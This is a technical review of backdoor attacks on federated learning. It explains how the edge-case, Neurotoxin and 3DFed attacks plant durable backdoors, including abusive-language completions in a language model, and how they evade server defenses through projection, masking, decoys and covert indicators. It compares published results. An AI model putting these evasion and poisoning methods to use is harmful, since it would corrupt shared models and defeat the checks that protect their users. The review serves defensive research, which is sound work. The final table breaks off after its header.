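In the proof, the layer's new weights must satisfy two conditions. The layer's output must stay the same for each ordinary input, and its output for each edge-case input must equal what the old layer would have produced for a slightly changed version of that input. The later layers then give the edge-case input the same prediction as they would give the changed version. Both conditions are linear equations in the weights, which have a solution if the rows of the activation matrix are linearly independent.

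The proof also shows why rare inputs are better targets. If an edge-case input produces almost the same activations at the layer as an ordinary input, the weights must change a lot to change the output for one but not the other. For example, to shift the edge-case output by 0.1, the weights must change by at least 0.1 if the two inputs' activations are 1 apart, and by at least 10 if they are 0.01 apart.

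The theorem implies that if no small weight change could backdoor a model, the model would also resist adversarial examples. Nobody knows how to build models that fully resist adversarial examples, so Wang and colleagues conclude that backdoors are unavoidable for now.

The condition on the activation matrix is hard to meet. The matrix has one row per example and one column per input to the layer, so its rows can't be independent if there are more examples than columns. To cover all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a layer would need at least 50,000 inputs, but the last layer of the network in Wang and colleagues' tests has 512. Another reviewer of their paper doubted the condition because activations in real networks are highly correlated.

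Even where the condition holds, the theorem shows only that backdoored weights exist. It doesn't show that an attacker can move the global model to them while the server clips or rejects updates, so it doesn't rule out an effective server-side defense.

The second result is that detecting a backdoor is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. Wang and colleagues define detection as deciding whether a network agrees with a correct labeling function on every possible input. They show how to turn any 3-SAT problem, a standard NP-hard logic problem, into a network that outputs zero everywhere unless the problem has a solution. Anyone who could always tell whether such a network ever outputs anything other than zero could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem.

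This result applies to exact detection in the worst case, but a server would still benefit from a check that catches most backdoors in ordinary networks. The definition is also so broad that it includes a model with 90% clean accuracy, which disagrees with g on many inputs without having a backdoor.

The third result is that a backdoor can occupy such a tiny part of the input space that a search following the model's gradients would almost certainly miss it. The proof compares two functions that differ only where the average of the n input values is greater than 1/2. Wang and colleagues say that this region has a probability of at most e^(−n/2) when inputs are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. This is a mistake, since the average exceeds 1/2 half the time. The argument works if the threshold is 3/4, which makes the probability at most e^(−n/8). But real images aren't spread uniformly over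 all possible pixel values, and the example shows only that such backdoors can exist, not that mislabeled Southwest planes are one of them.

### The original tests

Most of the evidence for the attack therefore comes from experiments. In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues let one attacker take part in every tenth round. For CIFAR-10, they used 200 clients, ten per round, and a starting model with 77.68% accuracy. They plot their results as curves and describe them in words.

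Clipping and RFA slowed the data-only attack but did not stop it. On CIFAR-10, Krum and Multi-Krum both stopped it, because training on the poisoned data made the update too large. On tweets, only Krum stopped it.

With a suitably small δ, the projected attack got past all five defenses tested: clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum, RFA and weak noise. Krum helped the attacker, because whenever it picks the malicious update, the server discards all the honest updates from that round. The projected and scaled attack got past the other four defenses. Wang and colleagues did not test it against Krum, where scaling is pointless.

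When the attacker took part less often, or controlled as few as 0.5% of the clients, the backdoor took longer to plant but still appeared if training ran long enough. Narrower networks were harder to backdoor but less accurate on the main task.

### Later tests, version by version

Nguyen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *FedGrad*, tested all three versions under harsher conditions. The attacker controlled 25% of the clients and the server selected clients at random, so an average of 2.5 of the ten clients in each CIFAR-10 round were malicious. The table shows the attack success rates. "Collapsed" means that clean accuracy fell to 10%, the score a model gets by giving every image the same label when ten classes are equally common.

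| Defense | CIFAR-10: data-only | CIFAR-10: projected | CIFAR-10: projected and scaled | EMNIST: data-only | EMNIST: projected | EMNIST: projected and scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.43% | 71.44% | collapsed | 95.02% | collapsed | collapsed |
| Krum | 12.76% | 18.78% | 11.74% | 98.88% | 89.96% | 96.74% |
| Multi-Krum | 67.35% | 67.38% | collapsed | 94.87% | 96.65% | collapsed |
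| RFA | 88.27% | 88.23% | 95.41% | 97.91% | 98.01% | 96.88% |
| FLAME | 71.43% | 72.42% | 76.53% | 96.97% | 95.98% | 96.26% |

The paper describes these figures as the best accuracy each method reached within 1,000 rounds, but does not specify whether that means the best round for the defense or for the attack. For Krum, the 18.78% may understate the danger, because its protection against the projected attack on CIFAR-10 broke down around round 640, when the model began to converge.

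Under these conditions, the data-only attack succeeded against Multi-Krum, which had stopped it on CIFAR-10 in the original tests. The number of attackers probably explains much of the difference. Multi-Krum can tolerate at most three attackers among ten clients, and when 25% of clients are attackers, about one round in five exceeds that limit.

Dao and colleagues report that, with 10% of the clients malicious, the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 over its last 30 rounds was 46.8% with clipping and 46.6% without it. On FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset sorted by writer, the rates were 93.8% and 91.6%. Clipping didn't lower the success rate because this attack doesn't rely on long updates.

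Their results also show what the choice of inputs contributes. Under Krum, a fixed pixel pattern reached only 5.1% on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on FEMNIST, whereas the edge-case backdoor reached 32.5% and 96.5%. Under Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, the figures were 12.2% for the pattern and 35.4% for the edge cases, although the server rejected about 83% of the malicious updates in both tests and knew how many attackers were in each round. (The text of the paper says that Multi-Krum kept the edge-case attack below 20%, which its own table contradicts.)

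Which backdoor lasted longer depended on the dataset. On FEMNIST without a defense, the edge-case backdoor lasted 198 rounds after the attack ended, and the pixel-pattern backdoor lasted 48. On CIFAR-10, the edge-case backdoor had a lifespan of zero because its success rate was already below 50% when the attack ended, while the pixel-pattern backdoor lasted 263 rounds.

*Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared projected attacks with and without edge-case inputs. Without a defense, using edge cases raised the success rate from 14.44% to 55.10% on CIFAR-10 and from 10% to 96% on EMNIST. Projection hides the update, but success in planting the backdoor seems to depend mostly on the choice of inputs.

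Huang and colleagues also tested weak noise. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack's success rate only from 55.10% to 53.06%, while clean accuracy fell from 87.14% to 73.84%. On EMNIST, the success rate fell from 96% to 89%. A reviewer of the original paper was surprised that noise had so little effect in its experiments and suspected that Wang and colleagues had set the noise badly. Huang and colleagues' result makes that explanation less likely, at least for the projected attack, because their noise was strong enough to damage the model and still didn't remove the backdoor.

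In Nguyen, Wong and colleagues' tests of the projected and scaled attack, scaling often destroyed the model. A global model that labels every image "truck" has a backdoor success rate of 100%, but anyone who used it would notice. Several attackers probably scaled their updates in the same round and changed the model too much, as happened with simultaneous DBA submissions. Where the model still worked, scaling helped the attacker only a little. Against RFA on CIFAR-10, it raised the success rate by about seven points and lowered clean accuracy by about eleven.

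The attack succeeded more often under RFA than under plain averaging in all three of these later papers, on both images and handwriting. Multi-Krum didn't come close to stopping the attack in any of them, and in Huang and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10 it raised the success rate from 55.10% to 60.2%. The results for Krum conflict. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the projected attack reached 59.18% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on EMNIST against Krum, almost the reverse of the figures in the table. Since Krum adopts a single update in each round, the success rate may depend heavily on whether the server picked a malicious one shortly before the measurement.

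The results for FLAME conflict even more:

| Test of FLAME on CIFAR-10 | ASR without defense | ASR with FLAME | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, FLAME's own paper | 42.8% | 4.0% | −5.0 points |
| Huang and colleagues, projected | 55.10% | 5.12% | −5.7 points |
| Nguyen, Wong and colleagues, data-only | 71.43% | 71.43% | −0.7 points |
| Dao and colleagues, data-only | 46.6% | 58.0% | not given for this attack |

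FLAME stopped the attack in the two tests where it also reduced clean accuracy by at least five points. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the added noise. If they are right, the noise may also be largely what weakened the backdoor, and FLAME's success would depend on how much noise the experimenters added. The tests also differ in the number of attackers and perhaps in code details, so this is only a possible explanation.

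### Honest clients with rare data

An honest client may also hold photographs of Southwest planes, correctly labeled. Its update will look unusual for the same reason as the attacker's, so a server that rejects one is likely to reject the other. Wang and colleagues argue that such defenses are unfair to people with unusual data, such as uncommon handwriting.

One experiment tested whether defenses also reject honest clients that hold the rare images used in the attack. It divided the images of Southwest planes between the attacker and ten honest clients and tracked whose updates the server accepted. Krum never selected any of these eleven clients. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted honest clients with Southwest images, but only when several of them were in the same round, because their updates were then similar to one another. Adding weak noise also affected these images disproportionately.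 As the noise increased, accuracy fell faster on Southwest planes than on CIFAR-10 as a whole.

In another experiment, they divided CIFAR-10 evenly at random among 90 clients, all of whom took part in every round. One honest client, client 0, also had 588 correctly labeled images of planes from WOW Airlines. The attacker ran the data-only attack with Southwest planes for 50 rounds. To measure fairness, Wang and colleagues used the accuracy parity ratio,

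AP ratio = p_min / p_max

where p_min and p_max are the model's lowest and highest accuracy on any client's data. A ratio of 1 means that the model works equally well for everyone. An equal share of CIFAR-10 is about 556 images, so the WOW planes made up just over half of client 0's data. If the model misclassified all of them but was equally accurate on everything else, the ratio would be about 0.5.

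Krum blocked the backdoor, but the server also rejected client 0. The model did poorly on WOW planes, and the AP ratio was low. Without a defense, the AP ratio was higher, but the backdoor succeeded.

This experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because Krum uses only one client's update per round. Even if the server had picked a client at random each round, it would have had a 57% chance of never picking client 0 in 50 rounds. The experiment therefore can't show how much harm comes from rejecting unusual updates and how much from discarding 89 of 90 updates. Client 0 is also an extreme case. The Multi-Krum results are more convincing, because Multi-Krum accepts most updates and still mostly left out the clients with Southwest images.

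Rejecting honest clients with rare data can also make the model less secure. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients half of the edge-case examples, correctly labeled, the attack weakened, and it weakened further when they gave them 90%. A server that filters out these clients loses the updates that would have corrected the backdoor. The filter may also reject them while accepting the attacker, because an attacker can use projection to make its update look ordinary and an honest client has no reason to do so.

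In Dao and colleagues' test, FLAME's filter performed badly in rounds with attackers. Only 2.6% of the updates it rejected were malicious, and it caught only 7% of the malicious updates.

Two of the later papers propose defenses that reportedly stop edge-case attacks without this drawback. Huang and colleagues score each update by two measures of length and one of angle, and discard the most unusual updates. This reduced the projected attack's success rate to 3.06% on CIFAR-10 and zero on EMNIST, and clean accuracy hardly changed. FedGrad, by Nguyen, Wong and colleagues, examines only the changes to the network's last layer, where attackers with a common goal leave similar patterns. It kept the success rate at or below about 8% for all three versions of the attack.

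However, FedGrad's filter also rejected 30% of the honest clients in a 100-round test on CIFAR-10. Its first step flags every client whose suspicion score exceeds the median or a fixed limit, whichever is lower, so it flags about half of the clients or more even if few are malicious. A later step clears flagged clients that have usually looked honest. Even so, clean accuracy in the 1,000-round test was slightly higher than with plain averaging.

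Clean accuracy can't show whether a defense treats honest clients with rare data fairly, though. The CIFAR-10 test images include no Southwest planes, so a model can score well on them even if the server has rejected every honest client who held photographs of those planes. To measure the harm, experimenters would have to give some honest clients rare data, as Wang and colleagues did, and report the model's accuracy on those data separately.

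FLTrust's clean reference dataset doesn't solve the problem either. Huang and colleagues point out that it probably won't contain edge cases, so the server would have no examples to help it tell a mislabeled Southwest plane from a correctly labeled one.

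## Neurotoxin: hiding the backdoor in parameters that change little

Neurotoxin, which Zhang and colleagues presented in 2022, plants a backdoor in weights that honest clients rarely change, so that it keeps working for longer after the attacker has left. This makes the backdoor somewhat harder to plant. An attacker can add Neurotoxin to most other attacks with one extra line of code, including edge-case attacks, which protect a backdoor by targeting inputs that honest clients rarely hold.

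### Why honest training erases a backdoor

Zhang and colleagues consider a single weight that the attacker has changed. Any honest update may undo the change if the main task also uses that weight, but honest clients have little reason to touch a weight the main task doesn't use. If the chance of erasure is 6% per round, the change has about an even chance of surviving 11 rounds. At 1%, it has about the same chance of surviving 67 rounds.

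A real backdoor is spread over many weights and usually fades gradually. Honest clients can erase it without seeing a triggered input, because they are still adjusting the same weights for other purposes. If they also hold correctly labeled examples of the targeted inputs, as in Sun and colleagues' tests, their training counteracts the backdoor directly.

A backdoor can persist after the attacker stops participating. Dao and colleagues report one on the Reddit dataset, planted by model replacement, that still worked more than 95% of the time 200 rounds after the attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore overgeneralize when they claim that even a strong attacker on an undefended system must keep participating to maintain a backdoor. How fast a backdoor fades depends on how much the honest clients' updates change the weights that carry it, and Neurotoxin tries to control this.

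### Masking the weights that honest clients change most

Most of the length of an aggregated honest update comes from a small number of entries, sometimes called heavy hitters. An attacker who stays away from these entries avoids the places where honest clients push hardest. The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker takes the previous round's aggregate update g, which is the change the server made to the global model, as a forecast of what honest clients will change next.
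2. It ranks the entries of g by absolute value and marks the top k%.
3. It computes a gradient on its poisoned data, sets the marked entries to zero and takes a training step with what is left.
4. It repeats the third step for each batch and submits the result.

With k = 0, nothing is marked and the attack is the ordinary one.

The paper's text and its algorithm define the mask differently. In the text, the attacker changes only the "bottom-k%" of the entries, while in the algorithm it changes all but the top k%. With k at 5%, the attacker could change 5% of the weights under the first definition and 95% under the second. The experiments fit the algorithm, because in them k = 0 is the unmodified attack and the backdoor fails when k is large. *FedSurrogate* (2026), a paper on a new defense, repeats the bottom-k% version.

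The next table applies the mask to a model with ten weights, with k at 20%.

| Weight | Previous aggregate update | Attacker's step | Attacker's step after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | −0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 4 | −0.01 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 8 | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
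| 9 | 0.01 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Weights 2 and 5 account for 99% of the squared length of the aggregate update, so the attacker does not change them. Suppose the attacker's changes reached the global model in full and honest clients then repeated the same aggregate update every round. Without the mask, the attacker would also change weight 2, and honest clients would undo that change in one round but need 30 rounds to undo the change to weight 4.

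The mask also makes the backdoor take more training, because the attacker has to plant it with weights that are less suited to it. The attacker most wanted to change weights 2 and 5, and without them its step shrinks from 0.79 to 0.47 in length.

The method also relies on predicting which weights honest clients will change most. If these heavy hitters differ from one round to the next, the attacker avoids the wrong weights. An attacker whom the server selects only occasionally may not have the previous global model, which it needs to work out the latest aggregate update. The backdoor can also cause errors on honest clients' data. If it does, their training will start to correct the weights that carry it, even if those weights had hardly changed before.

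### How long the backdoors lasted

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained an LSTM, a recurrent neural network, to predict the next word in Reddit posts. Ten of the 8,000 devices took part in each round. During the attack, one attacker joined every round and taught the model to complete certain phrases with abusive language. Two of the three sets of phrases used common words, and the third included rarer ones. The shortest attack lasted 40 rounds, the fewest the unmodified attack needed to reach 100% success on all three sets.

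The next table gives each backdoor's lifespan, which is the number of rounds its success rate stayed above 50% after the attacker left. Neurotoxin excluded the top 5% of the entries.

| Phrases and attack | After 40 attack rounds | After 60 | After 80 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, plain | 11 | 18 | 44 | 55 |
| Set 1, Neurotoxin | 67 | 110 | 197 | 235 |
| Set 2, plain | 17 | 25 | 78 | 108 |
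| Set 2, Neurotoxin | 70 | 105 | 123 | 173 |
| Set 3, plain | 18 | 63 | 124 | 159 |
| Set 3, Neurotoxin | 54 | 147 | 235 | 173 |

Neurotoxin lasted longer than the plain attack in all twelve comparisons. Once a 40-round attack on the first set ended, the plain backdoor fell below 50% after 11 rounds and to zero after 24, while Neurotoxin stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. The relative gain was smaller in longer attacks. On the third set, Neurotoxin lasted three times as long as the plain attack after 40 attack rounds but only 9% longer after 100.

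The gain also depends on k. With 80 attack rounds, excluding 1% to 5% of the entries lengthened the backdoor's lifespan on all three sets. Excluding 15% made it fade sooner than the plain backdoor on two of them, and excluding 45% left it lasting no more than 16 rounds on any. As the ten-weight example suggests, past a certain point the attacker loses more by giving up useful weights than it gains by avoiding the ones honest clients change most.

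Backdoors with short triggers are harder to preserve, because honest clients constantly update the weights behind a common word. With a three-word trigger, the backdoor lasted 78 rounds under the plain attack and 123 under Neurotoxin. With a single common word, it lasted 32 and 122 rounds. The attacker had spent 80 rounds planting the one-word backdoor, more than twice as long as the plain version lasted.

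Two further tests reduced the attacker's influence. When it took part only every other round, the lifespans were 11 and 51 rounds. When each round had 100 devices and the attacker was one of them for 150 rounds, the lifespans were 56 and 154 rounds. In that second test, the attacker supplied one in 2,000 of all the updates used in training.

On other tasks the gain varied:

- On CIFAR-10, with ordinary images of one class mislabeled as another, Neurotoxin lasted 279 rounds and the plain attack 116. Another table in the same paper gives 405 for Neurotoxin, perhaps because k was different.
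- The same kind of backdoor on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, lasted 1,723 rounds with Neurotoxin and 943 without.
- With the Southwest planes from the edge-case attack, Neurotoxin roughly doubled the lifespan on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, both backdoors faded too slowly to measure.
- On GPT-2, a much larger language model, and on film reviews, the plain backdoor was so easy to plant that Neurotoxin added little.

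Neurotoxin helped most on tasks where honest training would otherwise have erased the backdoor quickly. This fits the one-weight argument, since avoiding heavily used weights helps little if honest clients aren't overwriting the backdoor.

Clean accuracy on Reddit fell by less than one percentage point during the attacks, with or without the mask. On CIFAR-10, the model was 62.3% accurate at the end of the Neurotoxin attack and 65.2% at the end of the plain one. Both models later passed 76%, so they were still learning their main task while the backdoor faded.

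Dao and colleagues criticize the Neurotoxin experiments for using the same dataset to train and test the backdoor, which means the lifespans may partly measure how long the model retains particular examples. The malicious clients also shared one dataset, which Dao and colleagues say greatly affects how well model-poisoning attacks work and how long they last. Both problems affect the plain attack too, so they cast more doubt on the absolute lifespans than on the comparison between the two attacks.

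### Measuring how fragile the backdoor is

Zhang and colleagues also looked for a reason in the shape of the loss function. Near a minimum, a small change d in the weights raises the loss by about

½ dᵀHd

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss function's second derivatives. Its largest eigenvalue λ measures the curvature in the steepest direction, so a change of length ‖d‖ can raise the loss by up to ½λ‖d‖². They computed this for the loss on the poisoned data, right after the attack. On CIFAR-10, λ was 899 for the plain backdoor and 210 for Neurotoxin. In the worst direction, a change of length 0.1 would therefore raise the backdoor's loss by about 4.5 in the first case and 1.05 in the second. The trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature in all directions, fell from 2,331 to 668. On Sentiment140, a collection of tweets, it fell from 0.097 to 0.027.

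These figures suggest that Neurotoxin's backdoors tolerate changes to the model better. They don't show whether this is because honest clients push the model in directions that the backdoor doesn't depend on. Testing that explanation would require comparing dᵀHd for the two attacks, with d set to an actual honest update.

### The original defense tests

The server clipped updates in all of these experiments. Zhang and colleagues set the norm bound to 1 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on film reviews, the lowest values that didn't slow ordinary training. Neurotoxin's durability therefore doesn't depend on unusually large updates.

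Adding weak noise reduced the backdoor's lifespan on Reddit from 70 rounds to 41 for Neurotoxin and from 17 to 13 for the plain attack. Neurotoxin lost a larger share of its lifespan but still lasted about three times as long. Zhang and colleagues explain that the server adds the same noise to every weight. Honest clients already disturb the weights that carry a plain backdoor, so the noise has little additional effect there, but it has more effect on the weights Neurotoxin uses, which would otherwise barely change.

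Another defense, *SparseFed*, was proposed earlier by a group that included two of Neurotoxin's authors. The server applies only the largest entries of the aggregate update to the global model and drops the rest. This would block the malicious update entirely if the server kept exactly the entries that the attacker avoids. On Reddit, SparseFed weakened Neurotoxin but did not remove it, and the backdoor still outlasted the plain one.

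Parts of the backdoor could have reached the model in several ways. The attacker's mask is one round old, so the largest entries may have changed since. The server may also keep more entries than the attacker avoids. The malicious update contributes to the aggregate too, and may lift some of its own entries into the top group. Zhang and colleagues did not distinguish between these possibilities.

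Zhang and colleagues also tested a detector that compresses each update with a neural network, reconstructs it and flags the updates it reconstructs badly. On MNIST, it failed to stop the backdoor because the malicious updates had a low reconstruction error. They attribute the low error to the attacker training on realistic data instead of artificial patterns. If they are right, the attack passed because of its data, and the result is weak evidence on whether the mask makes an update harder to detect.

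Most of the experiments don't include a Krum-type filter. Zhang and colleagues give three reasons: earlier attacks had already beaten such filters, the filters require a lot of computation, and a server can't inspect individual updates under secure aggregation. The first reason is weak. Earlier attackers got past Krum with updates they had shaped for that purpose, which doesn't show that a masked update would also get past it.

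### What the mask may reveal

*FedSurrogate* argues that Neurotoxin is harder to catch with defenses that look for updates of unusual length or direction, but it gives no measurements to support this. The ten-weight example shows that the mask could help or harm the attacker, depending on what the attacker's update looked like before masking.

In the table, the unmasked step opposes the honest clients on both heavy hitters and lies at an angle of 144° to the aggregate update. Masking removes this conflict and reduces the angle to about 90°, which makes the attack look less hostile. But if the attacker also trained on ordinary examples, its unmasked step might contain −0.60 for weight 2 and 0.40 for weight 5. The angle would then be only 34°, and masking would increase it to 90° by removing the entries on which the attacker agreed with the other clients.

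The same applies to the sign check in AlignIns, which compares the signs of each update's largest entries with the majority. If the server checks the three largest entries and the majority signs match those of the aggregate update, the hostile step scores 0 and the cooperative one 2/3. After masking, both score 1/3. An honest update resembling the aggregate would score 1. The masked update scores poorly because its largest entries are in parameters that honest clients barely change, where the majority sign is close to random. This example is invented, so Xu and colleagues' tests of AlignIns, which included Neurotoxin, are more direct evidence.

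A server could also use its previous aggregate update to work out which entries a Neurotoxin attacker would avoid, then look for clients that left those entries unchanged. Zhang and colleagues did not test this check.

*SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared Neurotoxin with a plain backdoor against filters based on distances and angles between clients' updates. The tests used three image datasets, including GTSRB, which contains German traffic signs. The server picked ten of 100 clients at random each round, and a single attacker submitted about ten updates over 100 rounds. The table shows the attack success rates (ASR) at the end of the attack.

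| Defense | CIFAR-10: plain | CIFAR-10: Neurotoxin | CIFAR-100: plain | CIFAR-100: Neurotoxin | GTSRB: plain | GTSRB: Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.03% | 63.79% | 71.31% | 74.74% | 98.73% | 98.62% |
| Multi-Krum | 0.40% | 0.18% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| FLAME | 0.26% | 0.21% | 0.15% | 0.10% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

Multi-Krum and FLAME stopped both attacks almost completely, so the mask didn't get a lone attacker past either filter. In another test, three attackers each pushed a different target label. Multi-Krum again kept the average ASR below 2% for both attacks, but under FLAME, Neurotoxin averaged 41%, compared with 1.8% for the plain attack. The three Neurotoxin attackers reached 1%, 27% and 95%. The FLAME result is the best evidence here that the mask can help an attacker past a filter, but it comes from one unusual setting.

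### Does the gain in durability replicate?

Later researchers have mostly used Neurotoxin as a baseline for their own attacks, which gives them little reason to tune it well. They also let the attacker take part in fewer rounds. *DOPA* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate far below the original paper's and attributes the gap to the server selecting the attacker fewer than ten times, whereas the original attacker took part in at least 40 consecutive rounds. This explanation is plausible because the mask slows down planting, and a backdoor that was never planted properly can't last. The lifespans in the original paper therefore assume more access than a single randomly selected client would usually get.

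Two studies tracked the backdoor after the attack ended. Zhu and colleagues tested persistence without a defense, using three randomly selected attackers and continuing training for 900 rounds after the attack. They report that Neurotoxin faded rapidly, as did the plain attack and most of the others. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) tested Neurotoxin under FLAME on non-IID CIFAR-10. The attackers left after the first 400 rounds, and both Neurotoxin and a plain pixel-pattern backdoor then gradually declined. Neither study reports an advantage for Neurotoxin over the plain attack in its text, but both show their results mainly as curves, so the text could omit a modest difference in lifespan.

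Lian and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, in a side experiment to their study of DBA. They ran a single attacker with and without the mask, using the same data and sequence of client selections. The mask excluded the top 5% of entries. The table shows the plain attack's ASR and the change in percentage points when the mask was added, averaged over five seeds.

| Data and network | Plain, end of attack | Effect of mask | Plain, 100 honest rounds later | Effect of mask |
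|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5% | −8.3 | 17.2% | −3.8 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3% | −7.3 | 23.7% | −4.8 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 41.5% | −9.4 | 18.4% | −4.2 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 86.7% | −0.1 | 81.6% | −0.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 29.9% | −6.8 | 19.0% | −4.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 63.9% | −1.1 | 62.3% | −0.8 |

On average, the mask lowered the ASR in all six settings, both at the end of the attack and after the 100 honest rounds. Weaker planting explains the lower ASR at the end of the attack, but the backdoor should then have faded more slowly during the honest rounds, and it didn't. On ResNet-18, the plain backdoor kept 33% of its ASR over those rounds and Neurotoxin kept 31%. In the other five settings, the two shares were also within three percentage points of each other.

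Lian and colleagues warn that their adapted version may perform worse than the tuned original. They list three differences: the attacker estimates the honest direction from the previous global update instead of from honest data, doesn't further limit the length of its update, and keeps the momentum and weight decay from their main experiment. The first is hardly a difference, since the published algorithm also uses the previous round's update.

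The studies differed more in their experimental conditions than in their code. Lian and colleagues selected clients at random over 200 rounds, so their attacker took part in about 20, while the original attacker on CIFAR-10 took part in 250. Their trigger was a pixel pattern that appeared in no honest client's data, whereas Zhang and colleagues mislabeled ordinary images, which honest clients could hold with the correct label. All four later studies also used images, while the largest gains in the original paper came from text.

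## 3DFed: combining several disguises and learning from the server's response

Most of the attacks so far work best if the attacker knows which check an update has to pass. In Constrain-and-Scale, for example, the attacker adds the server's measure to the training loss. An update trained to pass a length check may still be detectable by its angle. In *3DFed*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who lacks this knowledge, sees only what any client sees, and has to plan for a server that may run several checks at once.

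3DFed combines three disguises: a constrained training loss, noise masks and decoy models. The attackers also hide small markers, called indicators, in their updates. They check the next global model for these indicators to tell whether the server accepted the updates, then adjust the disguises accordingly.

### What each disguise changes

The constrained loss keeps the backdoored model close to the previous global model. The attackers then don't need to scale up their updates, so a limit on update length hardly affects them. *MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025) measured the updates of 20 clients, four of which ran 3DFed, and found that malicious updates could be even shorter than honest ones.

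The noise masks make the attackers' updates less alike. Clients that plant the same backdoor tend to send similar updates, which FoolsGold checks for, so each attacker adds different noise to its own update. Wan and colleagues write that this doesn't weaken the attack, which is possible if the masks cancel when the server adds the updates. Suppose two attackers both want to lower the second of two weights by 0.2. Without masks, both send (0, −0.2), and the server receives two identical updates. If they add opposite noise to the first weight, they send (0.3, −0.2) and (−0.3, −0.2), which point in very different directions but have the same sum as the unmasked updates.

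In this example, the masks also lengthen each update from 0.2 to 0.36, which makes a length check more likely to catch it. The masks cancel only if the server accepts both updates. The disguises can therefore work against each other, and the best amount of noise depends on a defense the attackers don't know.

The decoys are updates meant to look suspicious. Suppose a server reduces each update to a single number and sorts the numbers into two groups. The honest clients score 0, 0.5 and 1, and a backdoored update scores 3, so it ends up in a group of its own. If another attacker sends a decoy that scores 30, the decoy ends up alone instead, and the backdoored update is grouped with the honest ones. Decoys had already worked against the two-group filters that came before FLAME. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes 3DFed's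 decoys as a way around defenses that reduce updates to a few dimensions.

In Wan and colleagues' measurements, the malicious updates blended in well. The cosine similarity was about −0.08, an angle of about 95°, both between malicious and honest updates and between malicious updates. Among honest clients, the angle was about 40° for one pair and 123° for another. A server that rejected pairs for being unusually similar or different would therefore have rejected honest clients first. However, these measurements describe a single example, and the similarity between honest updates depends on how the experimenters divide the data.

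### Reading the server's decision from the next global model

Each round, the server has to send out the new global model, which depends on the updates the server accepted. Suppose an attacker changes one otherwise idle weight by 0.5 and the server averages ten updates. If the weight has moved by 0.05 in the next global model, the server accepted the update in full. If it hasn't moved, the server probably rejected the update. A change of less than 0.05 suggests that the server clipped the update or counted it less in the average.

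The signal is only useful if nobody else changes the same weight. According to Yue and colleagues, 3DFed searches the network for redundant neurons, which the model hardly needs. These suit an indicator for the same reason that Neurotoxin puts backdoors in weights that honest clients rarely change. Unlike a Neurotoxin backdoor, which has to survive for many rounds, an indicator only has to last until the next global model arrives.

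Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker could already get feedback by testing the backdoor in the global model to find the right scaling factor. But the backdoor may fail this test either because it is too weak or because the server rejected the update, and these two problems call for opposite remedies. An indicator can show the attacker which problem occurred.

Secure aggregation doesn't close this channel, because clients still receive the new global model. The server could blur the signal by adding noise to every weight, as in FLAME, but only if the noise is large compared with the indicator. It could also look for clients that change weights all the others leave unchanged, though honest clients with rare data may do the same.

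### How many attackers, and how often

A single client can use the constrained loss and the indicators. Noise masks require at least two attackers in the same round, and a decoy uses up a client that could have sent a backdoored update. So the full attack needs several colluding clients in one round. It also needs some of them in the next round to read the result, unless the attackers can get the new global model another way.

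How realistic the attack is depends on the size of the federation. Wan and colleagues used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, and included exactly four attackers among the 20 clients in each round. Random selection would also give four on average, and at least two in about 95% of rounds. The attackers therefore benefited mainly from controlling a fifth of all clients, and the fixed schedule added little.

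On a network of ten million phones with 1,000 selected per round, an attacker who controls 1,000 phones would have at least one selected in about 10% of rounds, and two or more in only about one round in 214. An indicator would usually be several rounds old before another of the attacker's phones was selected, and there would rarely be a second phone in the same round to coordinate masks or decoys with. 3DFed is therefore much more plausible in a small federation, where a few compromised members take part in nearly every round.

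### Tests against seven kinds of server

Li and colleagues tested 3DFed against FLAME, FoolsGold and three other defenses:

- Under DeepSight, the server examines each model's internal structure and outputs for signs of what data the client trained on. It groups similar models, removes the groups that look poisoned and clips the remaining updates.
- Under FLDetector, the server predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and flags clients that repeatedly depart from the prediction.
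- Under RFLBAT, the server uses principal component analysis to reduce the updates to the few directions in which they vary most. It then clusters the results and discards the outliers.

They report that 3DFed evaded all five defenses when all its components worked together. Wan and colleagues tested the same defenses, along with plain averaging and Multi-Krum. They believe theirs is the first paper on a defense to include a comprehensive evaluation against 3DFed. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with moderately uneven data (Dirichlet parameter 0.9).

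The table gives the attack success rates and includes model replacement and CerP for comparison. CerP tunes the trigger along with the model and keeps the poisoned model close to honest clients' models. Wan and colleagues include test images that already belong to the target class when they calculate the rates, so a model without a backdoor scores about 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

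| Defense | MNIST: 3DFed | CIFAR-10: 3DFed | CIFAR-100: 3DFed | CIFAR-10: model replacement | CIFAR-10: CerP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
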